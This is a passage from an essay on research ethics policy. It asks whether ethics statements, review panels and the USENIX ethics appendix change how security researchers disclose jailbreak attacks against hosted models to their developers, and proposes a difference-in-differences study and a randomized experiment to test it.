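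"Influenced the design" could mean very different things. A team building AI tutors committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing them with diverse groups of students. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer might misuse. After several exchanges with the panel, the team committed to explaining the design's privacy protections in all its papers. This is mainly a commitment about what to write, though it may influence later developers.

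The survey is still better evidence of changes to research than the NeurIPS statements, because the researchers were reporting on their own projects, which they could still change. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) says the review remained a requirement for the institute's research grants after five years. This suggests that researchers and the institute find it tolerable, but not that it prevents harm.

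A similar review could make a jailbreak team plan how it will warn developers and store dangerous outputs. ESR also planned to re-examine projects each year through their grant reports, and a jailbreak review could do the same to check what the team had disclosed. Like a university review board, though, such a review would not cover most researchers who work at companies or independently.

### The rise in ethics vocabulary

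Security researchers now write about ethics much more than they used to. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four leading security conferences, going back to 2000, for ethics-related terms. These terms were largely absent well into the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers. CCS had the lowest share, at 16.5%.

It is unclear whether the conferences' guidance changed what authors did. USENIX Security was the first of the four to mention ethics in its call for papers and had the highest share in 2024, but all four mentioned ethics by 2017, which leaves no conference without guidance for comparison. The conferences also influence each other, authors may take years to respond to a new policy, and individual reviewers may have asked for ethics discussions too.

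The mix of papers may also have changed. In 2024, 88% of papers involving human subjects discussed ethics, compared with 21% of other papers. If those rates had always held and the share of human-subjects papers had risen from 5% to 10%, the overall share discussing ethics would have risen from about 24% to 28% without any change in researchers' habits.

None of the growth up to 2024 came from a mandatory section, because USENIX didn't introduce one until 2025. Hantke and colleagues left 2025 out of their count because authors could no longer choose whether to discuss ethics, so counting papers with an ethics section would only have measured compliance with the requirement.

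### Slow habits or better wording

Supporters of required statements can reasonably argue that one year was too short a trial. Prunkl and colleagues suggest that regular practice could in time produce a generation of researchers who think about the effects of their work and choose projects accordingly. Published statements also give newcomers examples to learn from, and 92% of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents said examples would have helped them most.

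Research on people offers some support for this view, since most researchers in that field now write about ethics. But that habit developed alongside review boards that can stop a study. Nobody has shown that requiring a statement would have the same effect without such a board.

Critics argue that authors learn to describe harms well without doing anything about them. Ashurst and colleagues found that in 2020 NeurIPS gave authors few reasons to engage deeply. Research funders have had similar problems. Prunkl and colleagues report repeated complaints about the quality of impact statements in grant applications to the US National Science Foundation. They add that the UK's research funding body dropped its separate impact section because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project.

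Written principles may not be enough either. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite McNamara and others, who found that professional codes of ethics had no significant effect on the decisions of people working in computing. A polished statement could even do harm if readers took it as evidence that the authors had dealt with a risk.

The evidence fits the critics' view better, at least for general statements. When researchers compared two versions of the same project, they mostly found either no change or only new wording, while the case for slow improvement rests on a few interviews and an analogy with human-subjects research. However, habits have had little time to form, because NeurIPS dropped its separate statement after one year and USENIX made its ethics appendix optional after two.

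### A study that could decide it

Researchers could use USENIX's policy changes to test the two views. They could collect papers on attacks against hosted models from the four leading security conferences, covering several years before and after 2025. For each paper, they would find out when the attack first worked, when the developer heard about it and when the authors submitted the paper.

The simplest outcome is the share of teams that told the developer before submitting. Let *R₀* and *R₁* be that share at USENIX before and after the rule, and *C₀* and *C₁* the shares at the other three conferences over the same years. The estimated effect of the rule is

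(*R₁* − *R₀*) − (*C₁* − *C₀*).

Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of changes that affected everyone, such as developers opening new reporting channels. If the share rose from 50% to 70% at USENIX and from 45% to 60% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the rule would be 5 percentage points, which is the 20-point rise at USENIX minus the 15-point rise elsewhere.

The dates would have to come from developers' records or the original messages, not from the papers. Suppose the share of teams that told the developer was 80% both before and after the rule, but the share of those teams that mentioned it in their papers rose from half to all. Someone who read only the papers would conclude that disclosure had doubled from 40% to 80%, although the actual rate hadn't changed.

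The two views also make different predictions about what will happen now that the appendix is optional:

| | If authors form habits | If authors only improve the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics sections while the rule applies | More specific | More polished |
| Reports to developers while the rule applies | Gradually earlier | No earlier than at other conferences |
| Reports after the rule ends | Still early | Unchanged |

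If authors reported earlier under the rule and then went back to reporting later, neither view would be quite right, because they would have changed what they did only while the conference was checking.

The main practical obstacle is that there are too few papers. With 100 in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error in the example would be about 19 percentage points, so researchers couldn't distinguish a 5-point effect from chance. They would need about 1,500 papers in each group to reduce the margin to 5 points. In 2024, the four conferences together published only 1,154 papers on all subjects. So the study could detect only a large effect, although measuring the delay in days might reveal smaller ones.

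The comparison could also mislead if careless authors avoided USENIX after 2025, because its disclosure record would improve without anyone becoming more careful. If a team wrote an ethics section for USENIX, was rejected, and resubmitted the paper to CCS, the rule's effect would look smaller than it was. USENIX introduced rules on sharing artifacts at the same time as the ethics section, so the study couldn't separate their effects.

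A randomized experiment would avoid most of these problems. When authors register a paper, the conference could ask a randomly chosen half of them for a general ethics statement. It could ask the other half which developers' models the attack affects, when each developer heard about it and which artifacts will stay private. Both groups would have the same duty to report flaws. Researchers could compare the groups by when developers received the reports and whether working prompts appeared in the published files.

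Authors usually register shortly before the deadline, so the experiment would mainly detect last-minute changes, such as an overdue email to a developer. To find out whether the questions created habits, researchers would have to follow the same authors through their next few papers.

Measuring harm would be harder still. A hosted model's developer could count how often people tried a published attack and how often it worked, then compare attacks reported early with those reported late. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that authors report the most dangerous attacks first. Nobody could make a complete count for open-weight models, because people can run their own copies privately.
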